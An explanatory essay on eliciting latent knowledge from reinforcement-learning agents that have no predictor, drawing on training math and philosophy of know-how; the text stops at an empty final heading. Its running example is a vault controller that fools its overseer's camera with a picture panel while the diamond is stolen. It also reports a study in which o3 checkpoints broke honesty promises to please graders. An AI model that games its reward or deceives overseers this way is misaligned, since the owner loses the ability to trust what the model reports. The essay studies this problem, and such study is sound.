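# Implicit knowledge in agents trained end-to-end without a predictor

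## The question and the agents it is asked about

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Some agents learn to act from reward or imitation alone. An optimiser adjusts, as a whole, a single neural network that maps observations to actions, until the actions score well. This is called end-to-end training, and it does not require the network to predict the effects of its actions. The network may still become very good at producing a result, and the people who rely on it may want to know what it expects to happen, especially where they can't check for themselves. It is not obvious that the question "what does it know will happen?" has a definite answer for such an agent. What looks like knowledge of consequences might exist only as action tendencies, which are dispositions to take a certain action in certain circumstances.

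The question comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about facts its overseers cannot see. The report that named the problem frames it around a system that makes forecasts, but claims in a footnote that it also applies to agents with no predictor.

### Policies, returns and models

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent's *policy* is the function that turns what it observes into a choice of action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as π(u | x), the probability of action u in state x. A policy outputs an action or a set of probabilities over actions, never a description of anything.

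The *return* is the total reward that follows an action. Many methods discount later rewards, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. A *value function* estimates the return expected from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Some methods train a policy and a value function together. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the policy is then called the actor and the value function the critic. The critic helps steer training, and engineers usually discard it afterwards.

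A *world model* is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the present state and action. An agent that has one can predict where each action would lead before it acts. Methods that learn such a model and use it to choose actions are *model-based*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the *model-free* alternative as "Learn a controller without learning a model." A model-free agent tries actions in its environment and keeps those that lead to reward.

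A critic complicates this a little because it predicts expected future reward, which is how *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the value function. But it predicts only reward. A *predictor*, in the sense that matters for ELK, is a component trained to output what will be observed if a given action is taken, so it has to cover much more. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a world model that predicts the raw states of the environment so that it can also encode and predict features that don't affect reward, which a critic doesn't have to track.

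Researchers in the field tend to locate an agent's knowledge in its model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced an agent that learned to play video games inside a simulation it had learned, describes world models as "an explicit way to represent an agent's knowledge about its environment". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* likewise treats the model as the part that represents the agent's understanding, but lists it as optional. That leaves open how to describe the understanding of an agent without a model.

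### A vault with a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the problem using an imaginary security system. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI operates it. The AI has a predictor, which takes in recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate predicted footage for how good it looks, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

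Footage can look good even when things have gone badly. Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the longer sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Before the vault acts, its owner could ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal and reject the plan if the answer is no.

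This is only worth building if the predictor has something to report. Suppose the search finds a plan under which a burglar leaves with the diamond while the camera receives a false picture. The predictor outputs an image of a diamond on its pedestal, and when the plan runs, the camera does show that. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering (the quotation marks are theirs), since otherwise it could not have got the image right. A predictor that accounted for the burglary but missed the tampering would have output an empty pedestal, so the computation that predicts the diamond image has to take the tampering into account.

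They make this more precise by supposing that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another might be the voltage on some wire. The predictor sets the variables for the footage so far and the planned actions to their known values, computes the joint distribution of all the others, and uses the result to predict the footage to come. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* somebody will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up in the joint distribution. An honest reporter would look it up there and translate it into human terms.

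Christiano and colleagues offer the Bayes net as a test case and expect real networks to be messier, with heuristics and bare correlations mixed in. For example, a predictor that had seen one particular trick a thousand times could output the right image from memory, with nothing inside it that corresponds to tampering. The argument is strongest when the plan is long and new, because the predictor then has to track what happens in the room to get the image right.

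Both forms of the argument start from a predicted image that turned out to be correct, and work back to what else must have happened inside the predictor to produce it. Without a predicted image, there is nothing for the hidden knowledge to explain.

### Footnote 65

Late in their report, Christiano and colleagues describe the goal as a training strategy that gets an AI to report what it knows, however training has shaped its mind. In a footnote to the word "AI", they explain that they focused on a predictor because it is the cleanest and simplest case, and that the problem statement "can be translated almost verbatim to model-free RL agents". They say the same of any other system that was trained by gradient descent and has acquired some "knowledge" that helps it score well. Gradient descent is the usual training method, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce error.

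In another footnote, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a more realistic SmartVault whose search uses a learned value function or policy, and says that in practice ELK would matter for each of these too. Elsewhere it says that the problem applies just as well to any model optimised by gradient descent.

A simpler vault is enough to test the claim. It has the diamond, the camera and the burglars, but no predictor, search or human ratings. Its controller is a single network that takes in sensor readings and outputs an action. Engineers train the controller end-to-end, with a reward of 1 if the camera shows a diamond at closing time and 0 otherwise. During a burglary, it can either close the door, which saves the diamond in 80% of cases, or lower a panel, printed with a picture of the diamond, in front of the lens.

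| Action | Camera shows a diamond | Lens covered | Diamond still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the door | in 80% of burglaries | no | in 80% of burglaries |
| Lower the panel | always | yes | never |

The expected return is 0.8 for the door and 1 for the panel, and the controller has learned to lower the panel. If the engineers had trained a critic alongside it, the critic would have converged on the same two values, which don't show what happens to the lens or the diamond. The panel would still be worth 1 if the diamond were safe behind it. The owner, who sees only the camera's picture, wants to ask the controller whether the lens will be covered and whether the diamond will be there.

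The formal problem statement in ARC's appendix begins with a network and a loss, the quantity that training reduces, and it allows a reinforcement learning loss. A solution to ELK must supply a modified network that does the original task about as well and as fast, and that also answers questions. The footnote is right so far, because the vault controller fits this statement. It is a network, its loss falls as its reward rises, and "Will the diamond be there?" is a plain question about the physical world, the sort that Christiano and colleagues want answered first.

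The last requirement is that the modified network must not give an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. In the SmartVault example, the evidence of such knowledge was a correct image that the predictor had produced. The controller has produced only a command to lower a panel. Christiano and colleagues decline to define knowledge. They give some informal criteria and leave the verdict to human judgment, because they think nobody would seriously dispute whether the system knew in their own examples. They expect the field to have made significant progress by the time such disputes arise. With the vault controller, the dispute arises before anyone has proposed a method.

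Using success instead of prediction as evidence does not establish that the controller knows the panel will put a diamond on camera. Its training can explain why it collects its reward in every burglary without assuming this knowledge. During training, the controller sometimes lowered the panel, reward followed, and the optimiser made lowering the panel more likely. The consequences of lowering the panel affected the weights then, but the controller may or may not represent them again when it chooses.

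So the footnote extends the problem statement to the controller without the reason for thinking there is something to elicit. Its wording partly reflects this, since it covers only systems that have *acquired* some knowledge. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, but it is uncertain whether the controller has a model of the world.

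A recent formal treatment has the same gap, in a place where it is easier to see. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, pose ELK for agents from the outset. An agent, for them, is whatever yields a policy for each set of circumstances, and a model-free controller could qualify. They then define an honest answer. The answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every alternative y′,

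P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o),

where o is what the agent observes and P_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world. Applied to the diamond, "no" is honest if the controller's model makes the diamond's absence at least as probable as its presence. If the controller has no such model, there is no P_A, and the inequality classes neither "yes" nor "no" as honest.

Friedl and colleagues come close to this problem. They assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and they grant that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. They also give some reason to suppose the agent has a model, citing a proof that an agent able to act optimally under every change of circumstances must have learned how its environment works. The vault controller has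 learned only to lower a panel and has shown nothing like that range of ability.

### No trained predictor, or no forecast

The controller may still forecast. The training code shows that no component was trained to predict, but whether the network computes a forecast depends on what happens inside it when it runs. A *forecast* here is an internal state that stands for a future outcome and that the network uses in choosing its action, whether or not anyone trained it to do so. Gradient descent keeps whatever raises the reward, so if an internal forecast raises it, one may well appear.

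*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* sorts its agents with this possibility in mind. MuZero plans explicitly by searching through a learned world model. IMPALA is model-free and counts as non-planning. DRC, a network with internal loops, also learned without a world model in its policy. The paper classes it as planning implicitly, though training history alone would group it with IMPALA.

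Knowing that an agent was trained with a predictor can also mislead. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents of this kind on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. They ran each predictor forward on its own and compared its internal states with the ones the agent formed from what really happened, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. On the cart task, one agent, TD-MPC2, reached 97.4% at ten steps when it received positions and speeds directly, but 29.6% when it had to work from images. Agents trained on the task's reward could still solve their tasks with forecasts that poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the agents may have found shortcuts particular to the task, or that the policy and value networks may hold predictive information that makes up for the bad predictor. They did not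 test which explanation is right, and they used only three toy environments. Still, if an agent can act well without accurate forecasts from its trained predictor, then having a predictor is poor evidence about what guides an agent's actions, and lacking one may be no better.

Language-model agents only partly fit the description of an agent trained without a predictor, because they first learn to predict text and later learn to act. However, predicting the next piece of a document differs from predicting the outcome of their own actions.

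For the vault, this means that the same training could produce two different controllers that lower the same panel in the same burglaries. In one, some pattern of activity represents the picture the camera is about to show, and the network chooses the panel because of it. This controller might still have no state that represents the diamond itself. In the other, the sensor readings of a burglary lead directly to lowering the panel, and no state in between represents any outcome. The owner sees an intact diamond on her screen in either case, so she cannot tell which controller she has.

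## How reward training turns consequences into tendencies to act

The same training could produce either controller because it conveys so little about an action's consequences. Lowering the panel covers a lens, gives a camera a false image and loses a diamond, but the weights change only in response to a single number, the reward.

### One update in the vault

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. In its basic form, the rule is

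Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(u | x),

where θ stands for the weights, α for the step size and R for the reward. The last term is the direction in which the weights have to move to make the chosen action u more probable in the observed state x. A reward of 0 leaves the weights alone, and a larger reward moves them further.

Suppose every burglary in the vault produces the same sensor readings. The policy for burglaries then consists of two preference scores, one for the panel and one for the door. To get probabilities, the controller raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of both. Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5.

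In the first burglary the controller happens to lower the panel, the camera shows a diamond, and the reward is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the panel's score rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, and the door's score falls by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The panel's probability becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), which is about 0.525. These are the updates that could have followed that first choice:

| What happens | Diamond afterwards | Reward | Panel's score | Door's score |
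|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller lowers the panel | gone | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| It closes the door, and the door holds | there | 1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| It closes the door, and the door fails | gone | 0 | no change | no change |

The panel and a door that holds lead to updates of the same size, although only the door saves the diamond. In both cases the reward function converts the camera's image to a 1, and the update is calculated from that number without using the image.

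Training comes to favor the panel only because the door sometimes fails. On average, the first burglary raises the panel's score by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.005. This is a tenth of the change from one rewarded action, so the preference for the panel takes many burglaries to emerge. The preference also grows more slowly as it strengthens. Once the panel's probability is 0.9, the average rise is 0.0018.

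Other things disappear along the way. A door that the burglar forces and a door whose motor jams both earn 0, so the scores carry no trace of why doors fail. Nor do the scores show how much better the panel is. A reward of 1 with a step size of 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 0.1 with a step size of 1, and under this rule the panel's probability keeps creeping towards 1 however small its advantage. (Some other training methods do allow one to work back from action probabilities to differences in return.)

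In longer tasks, even the link between an action and its reward becomes unclear. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, notes that the reward is typically one number for a whole sequence of text, which makes it very hard to tell which part earned the reward. If the vault controller switched on a light, opened a vent and then lowered the panel, a single reward at closing time would make all three actions more likely.

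### Critics and group comparisons

Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward and call the difference the *advantage*, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than usual. In actor-critic training, the critic supplies the baseline. At the start of the vault's training, an accurate critic would predict a return of 0.9 from a burglary, halfway between 1 for the panel and 0.8 for the door. The advantage is then 0.1 for lowering the panel, 0.1 for a door that holds, and −0.9 for a door that fails. The panel's score still rises by 0.005 on average, but with less random variation.

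The critic's 0.9 is a forecast, though only of return, and many language-model agents now learn without even that. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic's estimate with a comparison among several attempts at the same task. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains the appeal: the critic is typically as large as the policy itself, and GRPO does without it. For a group of G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the standard advantage of attempt i is

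Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose the engineers run one simulated burglary four times. The controller lowers the panel once and closes the door three times, and by bad luck the door fails twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the reward for success were 100 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would both be 50 and the advantages would be the same, so raising the reward does not give the result more weight in this kind of training.

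*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for a language model, gives a more realistic case. In a group of 16 attempts with one success, the success gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1.0 or by 0.1. That is about 3.9 times what a success gets when half the group succeeds. The rewards were noisy, so a small, possibly accidental difference could change the model as much as a real one. The developers therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation when training the model to search the web.

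Others have also dropped the division by the standard deviation, though practice in 2026 is mixed. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on training agents, and presents it with the division included. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the specialist models it later merged into DeepSeek-V4. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large language model, describes both versions. The model's developers divided by the standard deviation when training on reasoning problems, but only subtracted the mean when training on agent tasks. *PyVision-RL* (2026) drops the division for agents that work with images. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the spread of rewards over the whole batch of tasks.

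Dropping the division also has drawbacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that doing so gives less weight to hard questions on which only a few attempts succeed, though those successes may be the most instructive. It can also cause problems when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a small model that had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. The format was right 76% of the time with standard GRPO and never without the division.

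Subtracting only the mean does make the advantages from rewards of 0 and 100 a hundred times larger than those from 0 and 1. The advantages then reflect the size of the rewards, but nothing else about what happened. In every version, the controller also learns nothing from a group in which all attempts earn the same reward. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* leaves such groups out of training. Once the vault controller lowers the panel in every attempt, all its rewards are 1 and all its advantages are 0, so it stops learning.

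*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a result that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value estimate, as a critic would. It also cites evidence that group averages generally can't replace a critic when credit has to be spread over time. Either way, the training program computes the group's average from finished attempts, and the policy doesn't consult it as an expectation before acting.

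*GLM-5* also describes a stage of agent training that doesn't train the model to predict the results of its commands. When an agent runs a command, the computer's reply appears in the record of the attempt, and the agent can read it before choosing its next step. But the loss covers only the text that the model produced, not the replies. An earlier stage did include synthetic records of agents at work, which may have taught the model something about how computers respond.

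### Which facts a network has to track

Reward can still force a network to keep track of facts about the world. It does so when the best action depends on them.

Suppose the vault's panel jams on cold nights, half of all nights are cold, and one of the sensors measures temperature. Lowering the panel now earns 1 on a warm night and 0 on a cold one, while closing the door earns 0.8 on either. A controller that always lowers the panel averages 0.5, and one that always closes the door averages 0.8. A controller that lowers the panel on warm nights and closes the door on cold ones averages 0.9. Training therefore favours a network in which some signal differs between cold and warm nights and determines the action. A direct connection from a low temperature reading to closing the door is enough to earn the 0.9, so the network need not forecast that the panel will jam.

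In the original vault, where the panel always works, training creates no such pressure to track the diamond. Lowering the panel earns 1 if the burglar takes the diamond, and would also earn 1 if the diamond were away for cleaning. The best action is the same in every case, so a controller that tracked the diamond perfectly would earn no more than one that didn't track it at all.

Some facts matter a great deal to the reward but never change during training. The panel works only because it has a diamond printed on it, and a blank panel would earn 0. But every training episode used a printed panel, so the controller never had to distinguish it from a blank one. Training can build this fact into the weights as a strong preference for the panel, without any internal state that represents the picture. If someone swaps in a blank panel and the sensor readings stay the same, the controller will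 lower it just as readily.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known failure of this kind, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Running right collects the coin whenever the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent trained only on such levels doesn't need to look for it.

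*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests more directly what an agent ignores. The researchers trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They painted one empty tile blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. For DRC and IMPALA, the agents whose policies had no world model, access to the agent's internal activity did not improve these predictions, though it helped moderately in predicting their next moves. The paper suggests that the agents may have left the blue tile out of their representations because it didn't affect the reward.

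The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The prediction system already had the whole board as input, including the blue tile, so an agent might have represented the tile without adding any new information. A network can also carry information that the reward didn't require, either as a by-product of tracking something else or as a remnant of earlier training on text. We can infer from the reward alone which facts a successful controller had to be sensitive to, but not that it represents nothing else.

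### Knowledge in the policy or in its selection

The controller's behaviour fits the picture on the panel very well, even if no state in the controller represents that picture. One could explain this by attributing the knowledge to the process that selected the policy.

Animal instinct is a natural comparison. Suppose a young beaver that has never seen a dam piles up sticks wherever it hears running water. The dam makes a pond, the pond protects the lodge, and beavers with this habit leave more offspring. The pond then explains why the habit exists, whether or not any beaver has ever expected a pond.

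The comparison helps explain how an action can suit its consequences when nothing in the agent represents them, and it helps predict where the action will fail. A habit that arose because dams make ponds should misfire where there is the sound of water but no stream, and the vault controller's habit should misfire when the panel is blank.

The optimiser that trained the agent in the vault also had limited information. It received sensor readings, actions and rewards, but not the fact that the lens was covered or that the diamond was gone. At most, training established that choosing the panel during a burglary leads to more reward than choosing the door. The same would be true in many different worlds, including one where the panel is a steel shutter, the diamond is safe behind it and there is a second camera inside. The facts that distinguish those worlds were present in the vault and in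 any recordings of it, so tracing an action back to its training episodes may recover information that the weights cannot supply.

This matters for ELK because a reporter answers from the network's internal states. A connection from "burglary" to "lower the panel" carries some information, since it would probably not be there if lowering the panel had led to less reward. A reporter could truthfully say that, but could not work out from it what happens to the diamond. For the owner's purposes, then, there is little difference between saying that selection holds the knowledge and saying that the controller lacks it.

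### Turner's account of reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that training that maximises reward need not produce an agent that cares about reward or even has a concept of it. In his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. On this view, even if the controller does represent some outcome, that outcome need not be reward.

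Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. At that moment, the robot is mostly processing trash, cans and its own movements. The reward therefore strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it", which the robot can learn without thinking about the button.

Turner replies to the objection that training selects for agents with high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as earning reward. He points to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans who mostly want other things. In the vault, lowering the panel always earned a reward, showed a diamond on camera and covered the lens. Training gives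 no reason to think that the controller tracks the reward rather than the picture, or that it tracks any of the three.

Turner's first version went further and claimed that reward strengthens the computations that led to the action. He later withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods. It doesn't hold in general because, under the formula, the weights move in whatever direction makes the action more probable, which can create a new computation that produces the action as well as strengthen the one the network used. So even if the controller first lowered the panel because of some internal forecast, later updates could have trained it to do so without using that forecast.

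His account is about which outcomes agents come to pursue, and it allows for agents that make forecasts. Once the trash robot he describes is intelligent enough, it steers towards futures in which the trash is gone. Its owner could get answers from it about trash, though perhaps not about anything else.

The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a serious objection from the writer gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably find the reward-maximising policy if they can explore every state, but thinks that no realistic agent explores so thoroughly. In 2023 he added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which still covers the vault.

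Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, argue that working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well on many tasks, so more training should make a capable model more likely to find it and rely on it. They tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned some copies of each version on invented documents saying that graders reward finishing the task, and other copies on documents saying that graders reward honesty. Then they gave the copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

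This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend more on what it believes will earn approval. The behaviour also comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The copies that had learned that graders reward honesty faced roughly that choice, and the late ones rarely broke the promise to finish. But this doesn't quite refute Turner, because one coding task can't show that the preference is reliable, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the invented documents made honesty more salient in general. They also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader to achieve some further aim, whereas Turner's claim is about agents that value reward for itself.

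The tested models had been trained on text about graders and rewards before they began reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen a concept of approval they already had. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what difference such pretraining would make. The vault controller started from random weights and was never trained on text. If it has any concept of reward, it formed that concept from sensor readings, and it didn't need one to learn to lower the panel in every burglary.

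## Knowing how and knowing that

People can also do something well without being able to state the facts that make it work. A good cook may not know why her sauce thickens. Philosophers call this *knowing how*, and distinguish it from *knowing that* something is the case. The vault controller might know how to make the camera show a diamond without knowing that the panel has a diamond printed on it, or that the real one is gone. A reporter can only pass on facts, so it matters whether *knowing how* is a kind of *knowing that*. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1940s.

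### Ryle's distinction

Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), and returned to its themes in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against "the intellectualist", who thinks that an action is intelligent only if the agent considers some proposition before or while acting. A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, such as "that the door is closed", and can be true or false.

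In the lecture, Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. Learning these or any other truths by heart would not be enough to make the opponent a good player, because he also has to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it.

Ryle then considers a version of intellectualism on which knowing how means knowing that certain actions tend to have certain results in certain situations. This is the kind of knowledge the vault's owner hopes to find. Ryle replies that a man might accept any number of such generalisations and still not know how to cook or drive, while a girl with a knack for cooking might never have considered one. He adds that people can generalise from experience well or badly. If doing it well required another generalisation, about which conclusions tend to turn out true, nobody could start. If Ryle is right,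 the controller could make the camera show a diamond in every burglary without having any generalisation about panels and pictures.

Ryle also denies that skilled people know the rules "implicitly". He considers this an evasion, because those who say it assume that skill must consist in knowing facts, yet admit that skilled people are not found acknowledging any. The same objection applies to the claim that the controller implicitly knows what the panel will do. Unless that claim helps predict or explain something besides the lowering of the panel, it only redescribes the controller's tendency to lower it.

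### The regress

Ryle's main argument is that if intellectualism were true, no intelligent action could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version from three premises:

1. Whoever performs an action employs knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate the proposition.

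Suppose a guard closes the vault's door by hand. By the first premise, she uses her knowledge of how to close it. By the second, this is knowledge of a proposition, perhaps that turning the wheel closes the door. By the third, she has to contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also an action, so she must know how to do that too, which means knowing and contemplating a second proposition, and so on without end. She could therefore never close the door. Guards do close doors, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects the second.

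Intellectualists reject the first and third premises. The first looks false for things that people do by accident. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops wherever someone contemplates a proposition without intending to, as a driver might on seeing a red light. Against the third premise, the philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that people turn a doorknob automatically when they leave a room. They act on their knowledge that turning it opens the door, without having to say this to themselves first.

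A later version of Ryle's regress argument drops the premise about contemplation and assumes only that using knowledge of a fact requires knowing how to use it. Jason Stanley, an intellectualist, replies that if using knowledge of a fact is an action that requires know-how, then so is using know-how, and Ryle's own view also leads to a regress. Others have revived the argument by pointing to performances that are intelligent but not intentional, such as remembering to check a car's blind spot. Choosing the right fact to act on may be another such performance, in which case it would also require know-how.

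The regress refutes the idea that every intelligent action requires first consulting a fact. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to show only this. But the regress leaves open whether facts can guide an action without being consulted. The vault controller has no planning step, but that alone does not show that it knows no facts.

Even an agent with an excellent predictor has to do some things without predicting how they will turn out. MuZero, for instance, doesn't search a second world model to decide how to search the one it has.

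### Habits and skills

Ryle distinguishes knowing how from habits, even useful ones. He says that a circus seal drilled to perform complicated tricks and a recruit drilled to march acquire blind habits. But a recruit who learns to shoot or read maps acquires a skill, because he learns to recognise his mistakes and correct them.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, develop the contrast between habit and skill from Ryle's book. A habit produces much the same behaviour each time, in a narrow range of conditions, while a skill adapts to new ones. Practice keeps a habit stable but continues to change a skill, and Ryle says the skilled person "is still learning."

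Kasirzadeh and McGeer then apply the contrast to machines. A chess program that follows rules written by its programmers has a disposition more like the fragility of a glass, since it can lose to the same strategy repeatedly without changing its play. Reinforcement learning systems acquire their abilities through feedback. Kasirzadeh and McGeer consider the abilities of simpler systems, such as those that balance a pole, close to habits, and the abilities of those that play chess or Go closer to skills. They also find differences from human habits and skills. A trained network does not lose its abilities through disuse, engineers can copy them into another machine at once, and the network may fail after a small change that wouldn't trouble a person.

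By these standards the vault controller has a habit rather than a skill. Its weights stay the same once training ends, so one burglary can't change how it responds to the next. A skilled guard who found the panel blank would try something else, but the controller would lower it anyway. It may not even meet the definition of practice that Kasirzadeh and McGeer use for both habits and skills, which requires an agent to try something intentionally and adjust its behaviour in response to feedback. Early in training, the controller picked the panel by chance, and the optimiser adjusted its behaviour.

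A more adaptable controller might have more to report. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that skilled people come to treat features of a situation as reasons, which is why they can often explain what they are doing. They leave open whether reinforcement learning systems could do the same. They think it plausible that a sufficiently sensitive system would have to represent its reasons explicitly, but they offer no evidence from an existing system. On Ryle's own account, a skill doesn't have to come with explicit reasons. A good cook shows her knowledge in her cooking, and giving good advice about cooking takes further abilities.

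Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, doubts that Ryle's contrast holds up, arguing that it depends on confusing two senses of "automatically". A man who absent-mindedly puts his briefcase in the rubbish bin and carries the rubbish to work acts automatically in the sense that he fails to take care, which explains his mistake. A colleague who never forgets to switch on the burglar alarm also acts automatically, but in his case this means that he doesn't *need* to take care, and it explains why he is so reliable.

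This objection weakens any inference from the controller's speed or lack of deliberation. A fast, unreflective response might come from ignorance or from mastery, and to tell which, one has to see what the agent does when circumstances change. Psychologists test this by making a reward worthless and seeing whether an animal keeps working for it. Hertzberg also points out that Ryle cannot easily define a habit by its causal history, since Ryle locates the intelligence of an action in how the agent performs it. If so, the fact that a policy was trained end-to-end cannot by itself settle whether it is a habit or a skill.

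*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) credits networks with more knowledge. It argues that they have knowledge how because they can do things for which people need it, such as recognising images, translating and playing Go. Ryle's seal is a reason to doubt this inference from similar performance to similar knowledge, and so is the paper's own example of a network that mistakes an elephant for a car after someone changes a few pixels.

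The paper then contrasts knowing how with "knowledge with a rationale", which rests on an explanation as well as on past cases. Ancient peoples saw day and night alternate within every twenty-four hours and concluded that this happens everywhere, but it does not happen near the poles. An astronomer who understands the Earth's rotation knows both why the pattern holds and where it fails. The vault controller resembles the ancient peoples, since it need not contain anything that distinguishes a printed panel from a blank one.

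According to the paper, deep networks generally cannot provide such a rationale, because people cannot understand how they work. But this is a limit on what people can extract from a network, which could still contain an explanation that nobody has managed to read. ELK is an attempt to extract that kind of hidden knowledge.

### Stanley and Williamson's alternative

In 2001, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a form of intellectualism that doesn't require anyone to consult a proposition before acting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a person S knows how to Φ, where Φ is some action, just in case

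for some way w of Φ-ing, S knows that w is a way in which S could Φ.

The case for treating know-how as knowledge of facts begins with grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same structure as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". Knowing where to find the newspaper is knowing an answer to a question, so knowing how to play the piano should be too. One answer is enough, so somebody who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

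A person can know such an answer and still be unable to do the thing. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes her but still can't swim. To meet this difficulty, Stanley and Williamson require the person to grasp the way under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly how someone who can carry it out thinks of it.

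Critics find the idea of a practical mode obscure or circular. The philosopher John Koethe suspects that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it more precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that the machine can execute. Anyone who represents a task this way can perform it. Stanley tried to do without the practical mode. He said that the pupil knows only how she could swim after training, but needs to know how she could swim now. But suppose a good swimmer forgets how to swim and then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before. She learns how she can swim in her present physical condition, but she still doesn't know how to swim.

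Other objections come from languages that express know-how differently than English does. Russian has a verb for know-how, *umetj*, that never takes a that-clause or a question. Intellectualists reply that if a Russian sentence correctly translates "Mary knows how to play", the two must be true in the same circumstances, whatever their grammar. Even so, the grammar of English "knows how" is weak evidence about what happens inside a neural network.

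Memory disorders provide more direct evidence. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. This suggests that the brain stores some skills separately from facts. Intellectualists reply that HM needed someone to explain the task again at the start of each trial, so he still relied on facts to do it intentionally. The vault controller also improved through repeated attempts, but nobody ever explained its task to it.

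### What the controller could know on either view

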